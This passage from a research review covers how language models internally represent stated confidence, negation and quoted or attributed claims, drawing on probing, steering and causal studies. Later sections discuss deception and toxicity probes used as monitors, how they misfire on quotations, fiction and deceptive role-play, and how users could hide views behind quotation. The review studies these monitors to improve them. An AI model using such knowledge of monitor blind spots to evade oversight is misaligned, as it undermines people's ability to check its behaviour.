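Models can also state their confidence as a number. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether this number and the model's actual chance of being right share a direction in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In separate prompts, they asked the model to solve a problem and to only rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used a linear probe to predict how often the model would be right in 50 attempts, and a second probe to predict its stated confidence.

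In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence on new questions. The accuracy and confidence directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. On its own, this is weak evidence that the two are separate, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal too.

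A removal experiment gives stronger evidence. When the researchers removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96 to 99% of its explained variation. When they removed the ten that best predicted confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72 to 96%. Removing either probe's own ten directions eliminated almost all of its explained variation.

The angle also depends on the method and the prompt. When the directions were computed as differences of means instead of with probes, the similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence. It fell as low as −0.63 when the model rated its confidence and solved the problem in the same reply. The probes' directions can fairly be called orthogonal, but orthogonality is not a fixed relationship between confidence and accuracy.

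A model's stated confidence may partly reflect whether it will give its answer or withhold it. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered questions, rated their confidence and later chose between giving the answer to a user and replying "I don't know". In four models, confidence ratings expressed in words predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 AUROC. In two Gemma models, the choice and the answer's correctness corresponded to roughly orthogonal directions.

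*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that information about stated confidence gathers at the line break just after the answer, and that steering at the last token before the answer did not change the stated confidence. A direction taken from the end of the question, like the one for uncertain wording, may therefore reflect how the model is about to phrase its answer more than how it assesses an answer it has already given.

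### Where the "not" stands

The table shows the expected readings for five sentences along two directions, one for wording that expresses certainty and one for truth. The truth column refers only to the clause after "that", since the truth of the whole sentence depends on the speaker's state of mind.

| Sentence | Certainty of the wording | Truth of the clause |
|---|---|---|
| I am certain that Paris is in France | High | True |
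| I am not certain that Paris is in France | Lower, often on the uncertain side | True |
| I am certain that Paris is not in France | High | False |
| There is no doubt that Paris is in France | High | True |
| I am not uncertain that Paris is in France | Fairly high | True |

"Certain" is at the top of the confidence scale, so someone who is 95% sure is, strictly speaking, not certain. The projection for "not certain" should therefore be lower than for "certain", but not necessarily as low as for "I have no idea". "Not uncertain" should project higher than "not certain", though perhaps lower than "certain", just as "not bad" is fainter praise than "good". "No doubt" expresses high confidence but contains a word for uncertainty and a negation, so a direction that responds to single words would score it as very uncertain if both words counted as signs of doubt.

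The scope of negation usually matters more for certainty than for sentiment. "I don't think the film was good" and "I think the film was not good" mean nearly the same, so a model that attached "not" to the wrong verb would still get the sentiment right. But someone who is not certain that a mushroom is edible may still think it probably is, while someone who is certain that it is not edible has ruled that out.

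The second and third sentences in the table contain the same words in a different order, so neither sentence length nor the presence of "not" can explain a difference between their projections at the full stop. The projection at "certain" is less informative. At that point, a left-to-right model has already processed "not" in the second sentence but has not yet reached it in the third, so a crude rule that lowers certainty after any earlier "not" would also give the right result.

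The third sentence also separates certainty from belief in the affirmative claim. Let $p$ be the probability that a listener would give to "Paris is in France" after hearing the sentence, and measure the strength of the certainty, whichever way it points, as

$$c = |2p - 1|$$

Let $p$ be the probability assigned to a claim and $c = |2p - 1|$ the certainty about it. Suppose $p$ is 0.95 for "certain", 0.6 for "not certain" and 0.05 for "certain that it is not". Then $c$ is 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, so certainty falls and then rises while belief in the claim falls throughout. If every example favours the affirmative claim, $p$ is at least 0.5 and $c = 2p - 1$, so belief and certainty rise and fall together. A direction built only from such examples could represent either one.

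The definition of verbal uncertainty raises the same problem. For the third sentence, it gives 0.95 if $P$ is "Paris is in France" but 0.05 if $P$ is "Paris is not in France". The speaker makes the second claim, so researchers should use that as $P$ when they label test sentences.

### What the existing contrasts leave open

Ji and colleagues report no readings of their direction on negated, double-negated or attributed wording. Their method also makes negation hard to separate from uncertainty, because people and models often express doubt with a negation. To check their ratings, they found a second direction by comparing answers with 50 typical expressions of personal uncertainty. Of these, 19 contain "not", "n't", "no", "never" or "nothing", as in "I'm not confident in my answer" and "No idea, sorry". The second direction was very similar to the original in the middle and later layers.

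The direction could therefore partly represent that the model is about to write a negated sentence about itself. The Manhattan example is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because the weakest push produced "uncertain" without "not". Readings for "I have no doubt" and "I am not uncertain" would be more informative, because both use a negation to express confidence.

Miao and Ungar do not report such a test either, but their prompts contain useful contrasts. They built their steering direction for confidence from eleven versions of a prompt, which they sorted by the confidence the model stated. One version meant to produce low confidence tells the model to state a confidence above 50 only if it is "absolutely certain of every step". A detector of the word "certain" would therefore match the direction poorly.

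Several of the cautious versions of the prompt instruct the model to avoid giving a wrong answer with high confidence, while one of the confident versions instructs it to avoid giving a right answer with low confidence. In a pilot, ratings were low or moderate with the first instruction and between 80 and 95 with the second. The model may have responded correctly to "avoid", but the prompts also contain more direct hints, such as advice to lean towards lower confidence or to trust one's own reasoning, so it is impossible to tell which part of the prompt shifted the activations.

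In *Localization and Steering of Economic Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Wang, Pérez and colleagues studied a different kind of uncertainty, the unpredictability of a company's future or the economy. A firm prediction that sales will fall by 10% counts as low uncertainty, even though the news is bad. They made 200 pairs of statements from templates and had Claude write another 200 in the style of earnings calls, in which company executives discuss their results with analysts. Based on activation patching in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they chose the full stop at layer 12 and computed a difference-of-means direction there for each set.

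Each direction correctly classified every test statement from its own set. The direction from the earnings-call statements also classified all the templates correctly, but the direction from the templates was only 67% accurate on the earnings-call statements. It identified every statement with high uncertainty but only 34% of those with low uncertainty. The classification used the sign of the raw projection, without subtracting a neutral point. A classifier that used each group's average activation and the spread of the activations raised the accuracy to 95.5%, so much of the failure came from the way the researchers drew the boundary.

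The templates include negation and quotation, though not as a controlled test. Statements with low uncertainty contain phrases such as "no room for discretionary revision" and "without variance", while those with high uncertainty contain words such as "unknown" and "unquantifiable". Two of the nine sentence frames also quote phrases from the high-uncertainty templates, as in "Despite the talk of 'moving pieces'". If the program chose frames evenly, about 22 of the 100 test statements with low uncertainty included such a quotation, and the direction classified them all correctly.

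This is mildly encouraging, but each group has only five templates, so the test statements almost certainly repeat phrases from the training statements. The direction could have separated the groups by these phrases rather than by combining "without" and "variance". The same frames appear in both groups, so their effects largely cancel when the researchers subtract the averages. Perfect accuracy shows that a quoted phrase did not reverse the classification, but not how far it moved the projection.

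In the study's one example of "no doubt" from real earnings calls, an executive says there is no doubt that AI is reshaping work, and the researchers label the statement as low uncertainty. Their baseline word list counts "doubt" as a sign of uncertainty, so it would wrongly count this phrase as uncertain. The researchers used the excerpt in an investment experiment but did not report a projection for it.

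Other word lists have rules for negation. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counts "There is no doubt that" as a marker of certainty and subtracts negated versions of its markers. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) ignores a marker if a negation appears in the three words before it. Under this rule, "not uncertain" counts as neither doubt nor confidence. A direction that treated the phrase this way would show attenuation to neutral.

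*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* found directions related to the model's own uncertainty, derived from the scores it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. The directions carried over to other datasets, to stated confidence and to decisions about delegating a question. Steering along them also changed how often the model delegated. The abstract does not describe transfer between affirmative and negated wording. A user's "I am not certain" should change the activation along these directions only if it changes the model's confidence in its own answer.

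### Negated confidence in models' behaviour

Some behavioural experiments use negated certainty. In *Nudgeability*, Saxena and Upadhyay (2026) let reasoning models work on a question, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" at the end of their reasoning. Each model could then answer alone or call a tool for help. In all 18 combinations of nine open models and two tasks, the models called the tool more often after the negated sentence, with a median difference of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the differences ranged from 53 to 70 points.

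The models clearly responded to the inserted sentence, but "not" might have acted as a general warning. The sentence "I do not feel unsure of my answer" would test this, because it keeps "not" but should make the models call the tool less often. The changes in tool use also had little to do with ability. A median of 42% of the changed decisions suited what the model could do without the tool, only 2 percentage points more than if the changes had occurred on random questions.

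Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, tested finer distinctions of scope with 14,320 questions. For example, if Savir will probably be at a party, it is not probable that he will be absent, but it does not follow that he is certain to be there. They measured the accuracy of 29 models separately on questions whose answer was "yes" and questions whose answer was "no", and used the lower accuracy as each model's score. Only nine models scored above chance.

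Replacing "Is it incorrect that…?" with "Is it not correct that…?" changed accuracy by up to 64 points, although the two questions have the same literal meaning. Models may have misunderstood "not", but Hasan and colleagues point out that a question beginning "Is it not…?" can also sound like an invitation to agree. Even so, a certainty direction may give the right reading for "not certain" but the wrong one for "uncertain", so researchers should test both.

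## Quoted and attributed sentences

When a direction gives a high score to *My neighbour said, "The vaccine alters DNA"*, the score could reflect the content of the quoted words, the neighbour's attitude or the author's attitude. Experiments on negation have compared matched sentences in several models, but there is much less direct evidence on quotation. In their 2026 review, Schneider and Anastasopoulos still list it as an open question whether the difference between use and mention can be traced to a model's internal representations. Most of what is known comes from related experiments on role-play, conversations, characters with false beliefs, and claims that a prompt labels as correct or incorrect.

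### One claim in four settings

The table compares four versions of a false claim to show the distinctions a direct test would have to make. A value of +1 means yes, −1 means the opposite and 0 means neither.

| Sentence | Is the claim true? | Is the neighbour committed to it? | Is the author committed to it? | Is the author's position correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vaccine alters DNA. | −1 | No neighbour | +1 | −1 |
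| My neighbour said, "The vaccine alters DNA." | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| My neighbour said, "The vaccine alters DNA," but that is wrong. | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| My neighbour said, "The vaccine alters DNA," and that is right. | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

If $\tau$ stands for the truth of the claim and $e$ for the author's commitment to it, the last column is the product $\tau e$. In plain assertions $e$ is always 1, so $\tau$ and $\tau e$ are the same. A probe trained only on plain assertions may learn either one, and only testing it on the quotations can show which. The problem has the same form as the one with match and polarity in negated sentences.

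A direction for the topic of vaccine misinformation would score high on all four sentences. A direction for the neighbour's commitment to the claim would also score high on the three quotations, so this set can't be used to distinguish the two directions. Adding "My neighbour denied that the vaccine alters DNA" would distinguish them, because it keeps the topic but reverses the neighbour's position.

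The three quotations are identical up to the word "DNA", so a reading taken at that word cannot show whether the author agrees. Researchers should take the reading at the final full stop, or put the author's verdict first, as in "My neighbour wrongly said".

The test also needs true claims to control for the words "wrong" and "right". An author who adds "but that is wrong" to a true claim, such as "The vaccine uses mRNA", is mistaken. If a direction represents whether the author's position is correct, activation along it should therefore rise when the author rejects a false claim and fall when the author rejects a true one. If the direction only detects the word "wrong", activation would change the same way in both cases.

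### Claims that a prompt calls correct or incorrect

The closest existing experiment is by Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. Their prompts contain a quoted claim labeled "correct" or "incorrect", much like the last two sentences in the table, followed by a second claim that the first supports or contradicts. For instance, the description "Four children are playing in some water" may be labeled correct and followed by the claim that the children are wet. The researchers measured how the first claim changed a truth probe's output for the second.

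The experiments used school science questions and descriptions of pictures that the model could not see. The table gives the average probability that the second claim is true, as estimated by logistic regression at the layer of Llama 2 7B where it was most accurate. Without a first claim, the average was about 0.5.

| Material | Second claim | First claim called correct | First claim called incorrect |
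|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Supported | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Science | Contradicted | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Pictures | Supported | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Pictures | Contradicted | 0.10 | 0.19 |

Calling the first claim incorrect removed most of its effect for the science questions, but most of the effect remained for the pictures. Some of the picture claims are easy to guess without the description, which could distort these averages. However, Schouten and colleagues also compared each second claim's score with its score when it stood alone. By this measure, a rejected description still shifted the probability in the wrong direction, by 0.79 times as much as an accepted one. The model could not have been relying on its own knowledge of the picture, so the quoted content seems to have persisted even though the prompt rejected it.

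Part of this persistence may come simply from having text in that position. An unrelated first claim shifted the probability 0.72 times as much as the relevant one for the pictures, and 0.58 times as much for the science questions. Random characters also had more than half the effect. This confirms the need for neutral quotations as a control.

The researchers also moved Llama 2 13B's activations for the first claim towards "false". The probability of claims that the first claim supported then fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of claims it contradicted rose. So where the model places one claim along this direction affects where it places the next. But the researchers deliberately left specific people out of the prompts, so the results cannot show how a model separates a speaker's view from the author's.

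### What another person believes

Wu and colleagues ran an early test of how models represent verbs such as "believes" and "wants". "He speaks Lao" means the same as "He speaks the official language of Laos". But after "wants", replacing a phrase with another that refers to the same thing can change the sentence's meaning. For example, a woman may want to meet her neighbour Yuri Gagarin without wanting to meet the first person in space, if she does not know that they are the same man.

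In one study, researchers trained probes on GPT-2-XL and BERT-large to decide whether two sentences that differed by a substitution were equivalent. With single clauses, accuracy was 100%, because the probe only had to detect the verb. They then joined a clause containing a verb like "wants" to an ordinary clause, so the probe had to identify which clause contained the substitution. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2 and 51.0% for BERT, where chance was 50%. A probe for commitment could use the same shortcut by responding to "said" anywhere in a sentence, whether or not it applies to the claim being tested.

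Both models were small by later standards, with 1.5 billion and 340 million parameters. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) reports more encouraging results from a different test on Mistral-7B-Instruct. In one of the test's stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and does not see it in the other. The word "not" changes what Noor believes, but the pitcher holds almond milk in both versions.

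The researchers added a statement about the milk and trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads at the last token. Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on a smaller group in the middle layers could also predict whether Noor believed it, with over 80% accuracy. Some individual heads carried both kinds of information, so the model can keep a person's belief separate from the facts.

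These representations also affected the model's answers. When asked what the character believes, Mistral was right in only 33% of the stories with a false belief. Zhu and colleagues then steered it along a direction for "the character believes this, but it is false", which raised accuracy on these stories to 66%. Steering along a random direction left accuracy at 33%. Accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%, but the share of stories answered correctly in both versions rose from 31% to 58%, so the model had not merely switched from one fixed answer to another.

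*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes follow-up evidence that language models' representations of beliefs improve with model size and instruction tuning. It also reports that the representation of the facts is fairly stable, while the representation of another person's belief changes even with variations in the prompt that should not matter. A probe for what a quoted speaker believes may therefore need testing with more wordings than a probe for the facts.

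### Emotions that belong to someone else

Sofroniew and colleagues tested attribution in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 16 scenarios in which Person A feels one emotion, Person B feels another, and a later statement mentions both people again. At each emotion word, the projection onto that emotion's vector was high from early layers onwards. At a later mention of a person, such as "her", the projection onto the vector for that person's emotion was low in early layers and rose in later ones, while the projection onto the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

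The model had therefore linked each emotion to the right person and retrieved it when that person was mentioned again. So a high projection onto an emotion vector need not reflect the author's mood. If a calm user writes that his brother was furious, the "angry" vector may be active at "furious" and again at a later "he" that refers to the brother, and a monitor could mistake the brother's anger for the user's.

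In a further experiment, the researchers had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion. They computed separate vectors for each party's emotion when that party was speaking and when it was listening. The speaker vectors were very similar for the human and the assistant, and the listener vectors were also similar for the two. But the speaker vectors were nearly orthogonal to the listener vectors.

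The same pattern appeared when two characters with ordinary names replaced the human and the assistant. The model seems to represent emotions relative to the current turn, rather than with a permanent direction for each character. The original emotion vectors, made from stories, were closer to the vectors for the present speaker than to those for the other speaker. The model may represent the other speaker's emotion along a different direction, so a low reading on an original vector does not show that the emotion is missing.

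It is unclear which direction should respond inside a quotation. In *My brother said, "I am furious"*, the user writes the message, but "I" refers to the brother. Researchers could test this by placing an angry quotation in a calm message and measuring both directions at the quoted words and at the end of the message. If the present-speaker direction rose inside the quotation and fell again afterwards, it would be tracking whoever is speaking at that point in the text rather than the person writing the message.

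Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting record of a character's emotion that could be read even when the character was talking about something else. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 emotions in dialogues where characters showed their feelings, hid them or discussed unrelated matters. It was right 39% of the time when a character discussed a neutral topic and 71 to 83% of the time in the other four conditions, compared with 7% for guessing.

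However, the search failed on ordinary documents. The highest-scoring passages had little recognisable emotional content, and scores were low overall. The researchers suspect that the classifier had learned peculiarities of the training dialogues. A lasting record may exist in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or the model may retrieve the emotion from the earlier text when needed. A neutral reading at a later token therefore does not mean that the model no longer has access to information about who was angry.

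### Roles and fiction

Truth directions can also depend on who is speaking. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Google's Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, each paired with both answers. They trained a probe on the activation at "Yes" or "No" to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The training data included a conversation about "opposite day", in which the model is told to answer wrongly, so the probe could not simply learn which answer the model was supposed to give.

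They then replayed a conversation in which an AI discusses its own consciousness. The probe's readings reversed for questions on that topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings flipped with each turn. On the disputed topic, this direction apparently represented the current speaker's position more than a fixed view of the facts.

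Fiction had a much weaker effect. The readings for related questions hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun, and moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model also named Gemma. A good representation should be similarly little affected by a quotation. But Lampinen and colleagues took their readings at questions asked after the stories, so the results do not show how the direction responds to the sentences inside a story.

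Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found that truth scores moved much less during role-play. They had models play 15 characters from the past and scored false claims that each character would have accepted. For Charles Darwin, one such claim was that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light. After fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B passed as the character in 98% of identity tests, but the truth scores of these claims rose by only 0.05, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

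The character's opinions still had a small effect. Claims the character would have accepted scored higher than expected compared with false claims the character would have rejected. Other kinds of training had a larger effect. When the researchers made the model broadly misaligned by fine-tuning it on harmful examples, the scores of false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities rose by 0.28.

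The reason the two studies differ is unclear. Sturgeon and colleagues took readings from whole statements in the user's message, while the Gemma readings came from the model's one-word answers. But Sturgeon and colleagues' results changed little when they moved the statements into the model's reply, so position probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The Gemma conversations were also longer and covered topics such as consciousness, where the model's initial view may have been weaker.

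*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains why a speaker's role can mislead a truth probe. A model in an honest role is supposed to give the true answer, so a probe trained only on honest roles can learn to detect either the truth or the expected answer. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences has a similar problem. In the study's game, probes trained on the honest role still detected the truth in the middle layers when the model had a deceptive role, and their predictions reversed only in later layers. The study recommends applying one fixed probe to every condition and comparing it with probes retrained for each. For quotations, this would show whether the information about truth has disappeared or moved to another direction.

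Claims from a novel can also score as true along a truth direction. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, and each worked well on the other four. One kind was facts from fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Frodo never existed, so the probes must have responded to what is true in the story, even without a phrase such as "in the novel".

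The probes failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies in this setting, because the user expected false ones. A probe that tracked only the facts would have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked the user's expectations would have an AUROC near 1. The actual value was about 0.55, so the probes did neither reliably. A probe trained on all the kinds of data did well on each, so the information was present, but training on ordinary facts had not produced a direction that worked in both settings.

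### Classifiers that confuse use and mention

Such errors matter in content moderation because people who oppose hate speech or misinformation often have to repeat it, and a system that responds only to the repeated words will flag them too. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this with pairs of harmful statements and replies to them. They asked models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it, and separately whether it was hateful or misinformative.

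| Model | Mention of hate speech mistaken for use | Mention of misinformation mistaken for use | Reply flagged as hateful | Reply flagged as misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 18% | 34% | 26% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7% | 8% | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 20% | 23% | 9% | 10% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's low error rates for mistaking mention for use are misleading, because it also classified half of the texts that used misinformation as only mentioning it. GPT-4's errors on the two tasks were linked. It wrongly flagged 16% of the replies for which it had confused use and mention, but only 5% of the others.

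Quotation marks did not help the models. Among replies to misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of those with quotation marks and 10% of those without. For replies to hate speech, the figures were 29% and 7%, but judging by these percentages, only 7 of the 90 replies contained quotation marks. Gligorić and colleagues also expected exact quotations to contain harsher language, so the difference may be due more to the quoted words than to the marks.

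The models made more errors when replies contained words such as "mRNA" and "vaccine", and fewer when the writer used strong terms such as "fake" or "lying". In the earlier example, the models might therefore make fewer errors with "but that is a lie" than with "but that is wrong", although both reject the claim. These error patterns suggest that topic words and signs of disapproval had opposing effects on the models' outputs, which did not always reflect what the writer disapproved of.

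The researchers prevented many of the errors by explaining the difference between use and mention in the prompt, giving examples and asking GPT-4 to reason step by step. It then flagged 1.6% of the replies to hate speech instead of 8.9%, and 4.2% of the replies to misinformation instead of 10.2%. Its detection rate for harmful texts fell by only about 2 percentage points. GPT-4 could evidently make the distinction in many cases where it had not done so with the original prompt. These models are several generations old, so their error rates are not reliable estimates for current models.

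### What false alarms cost

A probe cannot reason step by step about a quotation, because it only reads an activation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced a toxicity probe's score back through a model and found that two features in the first layer carried most of the signal. One of them is active on insults about people's intelligence. The first layer comes before most of the processing that could identify who is insulting whom, so a probe that depends on this feature will probably also react to quoted insults.

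Probes for deception have a similar problem. Researchers often train them by having a model repeat the same facts under instructions to be honest or deceptive. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that such probes often react to fiction and role-play. In their tests on Gemma 2 9B, the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in probe performance. Across ten datasets, a standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.69, and the best single probe reached 0.72. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset after testing raised the average to 0.80. They therefore recommend that organisations choose a probe to match the kind of deception that concerns them.

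How much false alarms matter depends on how common quotation is. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 messages make a dangerous claim and 500 quote it to report or reject it. A probe that flags 90% of the claims and 20% of the quotations produces 45 correct alarms and 100 false ones, so only 31% of its alarms are correct. A probe that flags the same share of claims but only 2% of the quotations produces 10 false alarms, and 82% of its alarms are correct. Testing only on plain assertions would not distinguish the two probes.

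Raising the monitor's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would also miss some real assertions if quotations and assertions have similar scores. Ignoring everything inside quotation marks would let people hide their own views behind a supposed quotation. To avoid both problems, a monitor has to detect whether the author endorses the claim, so its training and test data need quoted claims that the author endorses as well as ones the author denies.

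## Causal experiments: how "not" changes the model's computation

A model can represent the truth of a negated statement and still answer questions about it wrongly, as Laubrock's base models did. To explain such errors, researchers have traced the effect of "not" from layer to layer, changing activations to see which changes affect the answer.

### Early models that ignored "not"

The first large tests measured only the models' answers. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted a negation into 42,867 factual fill-in-the-blank sentences. BERT-large, an early transformer that fills a blank using the words on both sides of it, completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", and gave "fly" a higher probability after "cannot".

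In the largest group of sentences, BERT-large's first choice was the same with and without negation 45% of the time, and its full rankings of possible answers had an average correlation of 0.85. Rankings might be similar for any two sentences of the same form, so Kassner and Schütze also replaced the subject, for example "Einstein" with "Newton". In most groups, a new subject changed the ranking more than "not" did.

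Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, found a starker failure using 72 sentences from the robin experiment by Fischler and colleagues. After affirmative openings such as "A robin is a", two sizes of BERT always gave the true ending ("bird") a higher probability than the false one ("tree"). When the opening was negated, as in "A robin is not a", they always favoured the same ending, even though it now made the sentence false.

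However, the results depended on how natural the sentences sounded. Ettinger added 16 items from a later experiment, some natural and some not. BERT-large favoured the true ending for every natural negated sentence, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", but for none of the unnatural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad". Ettinger's explanation that natural sentences are probably more common in the training text is plausible, but the sample is tiny.

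Kassner and Schütze also tested whether BERT could learn negation. They trained a model from scratch to fill in blanks in sentences about 200 artificial subjects, half of them negated. If a subject was "good", for example, it was also "not bad". The model filled in 90% of the blanks correctly in sentences it had seen, but only 20% in new ones. After further training to label sentences as true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. BERT's design therefore allowed it to use "not", but training it to fill in blanks had not taught it to do so.

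These tests cannot distinguish a model in which "not" has no effect from one in which the effect is too small to change the model's first choice.

### A change in preference that leaves the answer wrong

Zhou and colleagues measured the size of the effect in six base models with roughly 7 billion parameters. They put 162 questions into four wordings each, which gave 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same prompt with "indeed" in place of "not". Each pair has two possible answers, here "dog" and "frog". For a prompt $P$, the preference for "dog" is

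$$\Delta(P) = \ell_P(\text{dog}) - \ell_P(\text{frog})$$

where $\ell_P$ is the *logit*, the raw score the model gives a word before it converts scores into probabilities. A model is accurate on the negated prompt if $\Delta$ is above zero. It is sensitive to negation if $\Delta$ is higher with "not" than with "indeed".

Suppose "frog" leads by 5 with "indeed" and by 1 with "not". The odds in favour of "frog" fall from about 148 to 1 to less than 3 to 1, but the model still answers "frog". This result is typical and explains the earlier figures of 45 to 58% for accuracy and 95 to 98% for sensitivity. On the affirmative prompts, accuracy was 92 to 97%.

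The high sensitivity is not due to a chance choice of answers. Zhou and colleagues replaced the answers with random pairs of words 500 times, and the average shift was never as large as with the original answers. Using several correct and incorrect answers per prompt raised accuracy on negated prompts only to 53–64%.

The training history of OLMo 2, one of the models, suggests that accuracy near 50% does not come from guessing. Early in training, its accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply, then recovered and levelled off, whereas guessing would have kept it near 50%. OLMo 2 seems to have first learned to favour the affirmative answer, although it was already sensitive to "not".

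The difference between accuracy and sensitivity also affects how to read an analysis of GPT-2 small. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, compared the probability of the same word $t$ after an affirmative text $a$ and a negated text $n$:

$$NES = \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid n)$$

They count a positive score as a failure. But for the word "Paris" and the texts "The capital of France is" and "The capital of France is not", a positive score means that "not" correctly made "Paris" less likely. For sentences about capitals, the average score was 2.04, a nearly eightfold drop in probability, and the reported failure rate was 100%.

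Al Mofael and colleagues found the largest effects in attention heads in layers 4 to 6 of 12. When they disabled these heads in the negated text, the score rose, so the word became even less likely after "not". The researchers note that the heads may therefore have been supporting the affirmative answer. But on 360 more natural pairs, disabling the heads slightly lowered the average score, from 0.762 to 0.755. GPT-2 small may also be too weak for this purpose. Tariq, Cong and colleagues found in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* that its accuracy on artificial negation problems was close to random. The results are some evidence that heads in the middle layers matter, but they don't show how a competent model handles "not".

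### From "not" to a meaning for the whole phrase

Zhou and colleagues traced the steps in two more capable models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They first tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the activation at the negated word ("amphibian" in the example) if the preceding text contained "not" or "indeed". Both prompts contain an extra word, so the classifier cannot have relied on sentence length. It was almost perfect by layer 4 of 32 in Llama, so attention had already brought information about "not" to "amphibian" by then.

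At this stage, the model may only have added "not" to the activation for "amphibian". When Zhou and colleagues plotted the activations in two dimensions, "not" shifted them in roughly the same direction whichever word it negated. As explained earlier, a fixed shift cannot produce the meaning of the phrase, so the model must combine the two words later.

To find out where, they intervened at the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. In one experiment, they replaced the attention output in a few neighbouring layers with the output from the "indeed" prompt and checked whether the preference switched back to "frog". In another, which they call *attention sink* ablation, they let the last token attend only to itself and to the first token of the text, which carries no useful information. This stopped attention from bringing in anything from "not amphibian". It changes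 the model's processing fairly little, because on these prompts the last token already gives 64 to 80% of its attention to those two tokens.

Both experiments identified the same part of Llama, the layers around layer 14. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when the researchers interfered with attention there, so these layers bring in information that the model needs to answer correctly.

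That information could take two forms. The model might build a representation of the meaning of "not Y", where Y is the negated phrase, and use it to raise the scores of suitable answers. Zhou and colleagues call this *construction*. Or it might start from everything that fits the rest of the prompt and lower the scores of words related to Y, which they call *suppression*.

They looked for both with the *logit lens*, which takes a vector from an earlier layer and converts it into word scores using the model's final step. The scores show which words the vector would raise or lower if it acted on the output directly. Attention in the middle layers raised "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". When the negated phrase mentioned Europe, attention in these layers lowered "Europeans" and "europe".

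To count such cases, Zhou and colleagues gave the ten highest-scoring words from each of layers 10 to 18 to another language model, which marked the words related to "not Y". It found at least one such word for more than 80% of the prompts. The same procedure with the ten lowest-scoring words found words related to Y for more than 30% of the prompts. Both kinds of evidence were most common at layer 14, where the interventions had the largest effect. They conclude that the models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction.

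The evidence for construction at layer 14 is good, but the comparison of 80% with 30% is weaker than it looks. A prompt counts if just one of 90 words fits. The labelling model's instructions were to leave out weak or uncertain links, but the worked example in them counts "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable", because something that does not decompose remains. Running the labelling model on the "indeed" prompts would show how often it finds a fitting word by chance. The lowest-scoring words may also be harder to interpret in general. In later layers, the researchers mostly could not make sense of the words that individual features lowered. Suppression could therefore be stronger than 30% suggests. Neither percentage measures how much a mechanism contributes to the answer.

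In the last step, MLPs from about layer 17 to layer 25 turn the phrase's meaning into particular answers. The researchers examined these MLPs with *sparse autoencoders*, which break an activation down into a few features. After a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". But they inspected only about 20 prompts, with around 50 features each, and found interpretable features for 8 of the prompts.

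These steps suggest where a projection will probably flip. At the word "amphibian" in an early layer, the activation probably contains both the concept and a marker for "not", so the projection onto an amphibian direction could persist even if the model has made no error. At the last token after layer 14, the projection onto the same direction should be much lower. Zhou and colleagues did not measure projections onto concept directions, so this remains a prediction.

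### Late attention that favours the wrong answer

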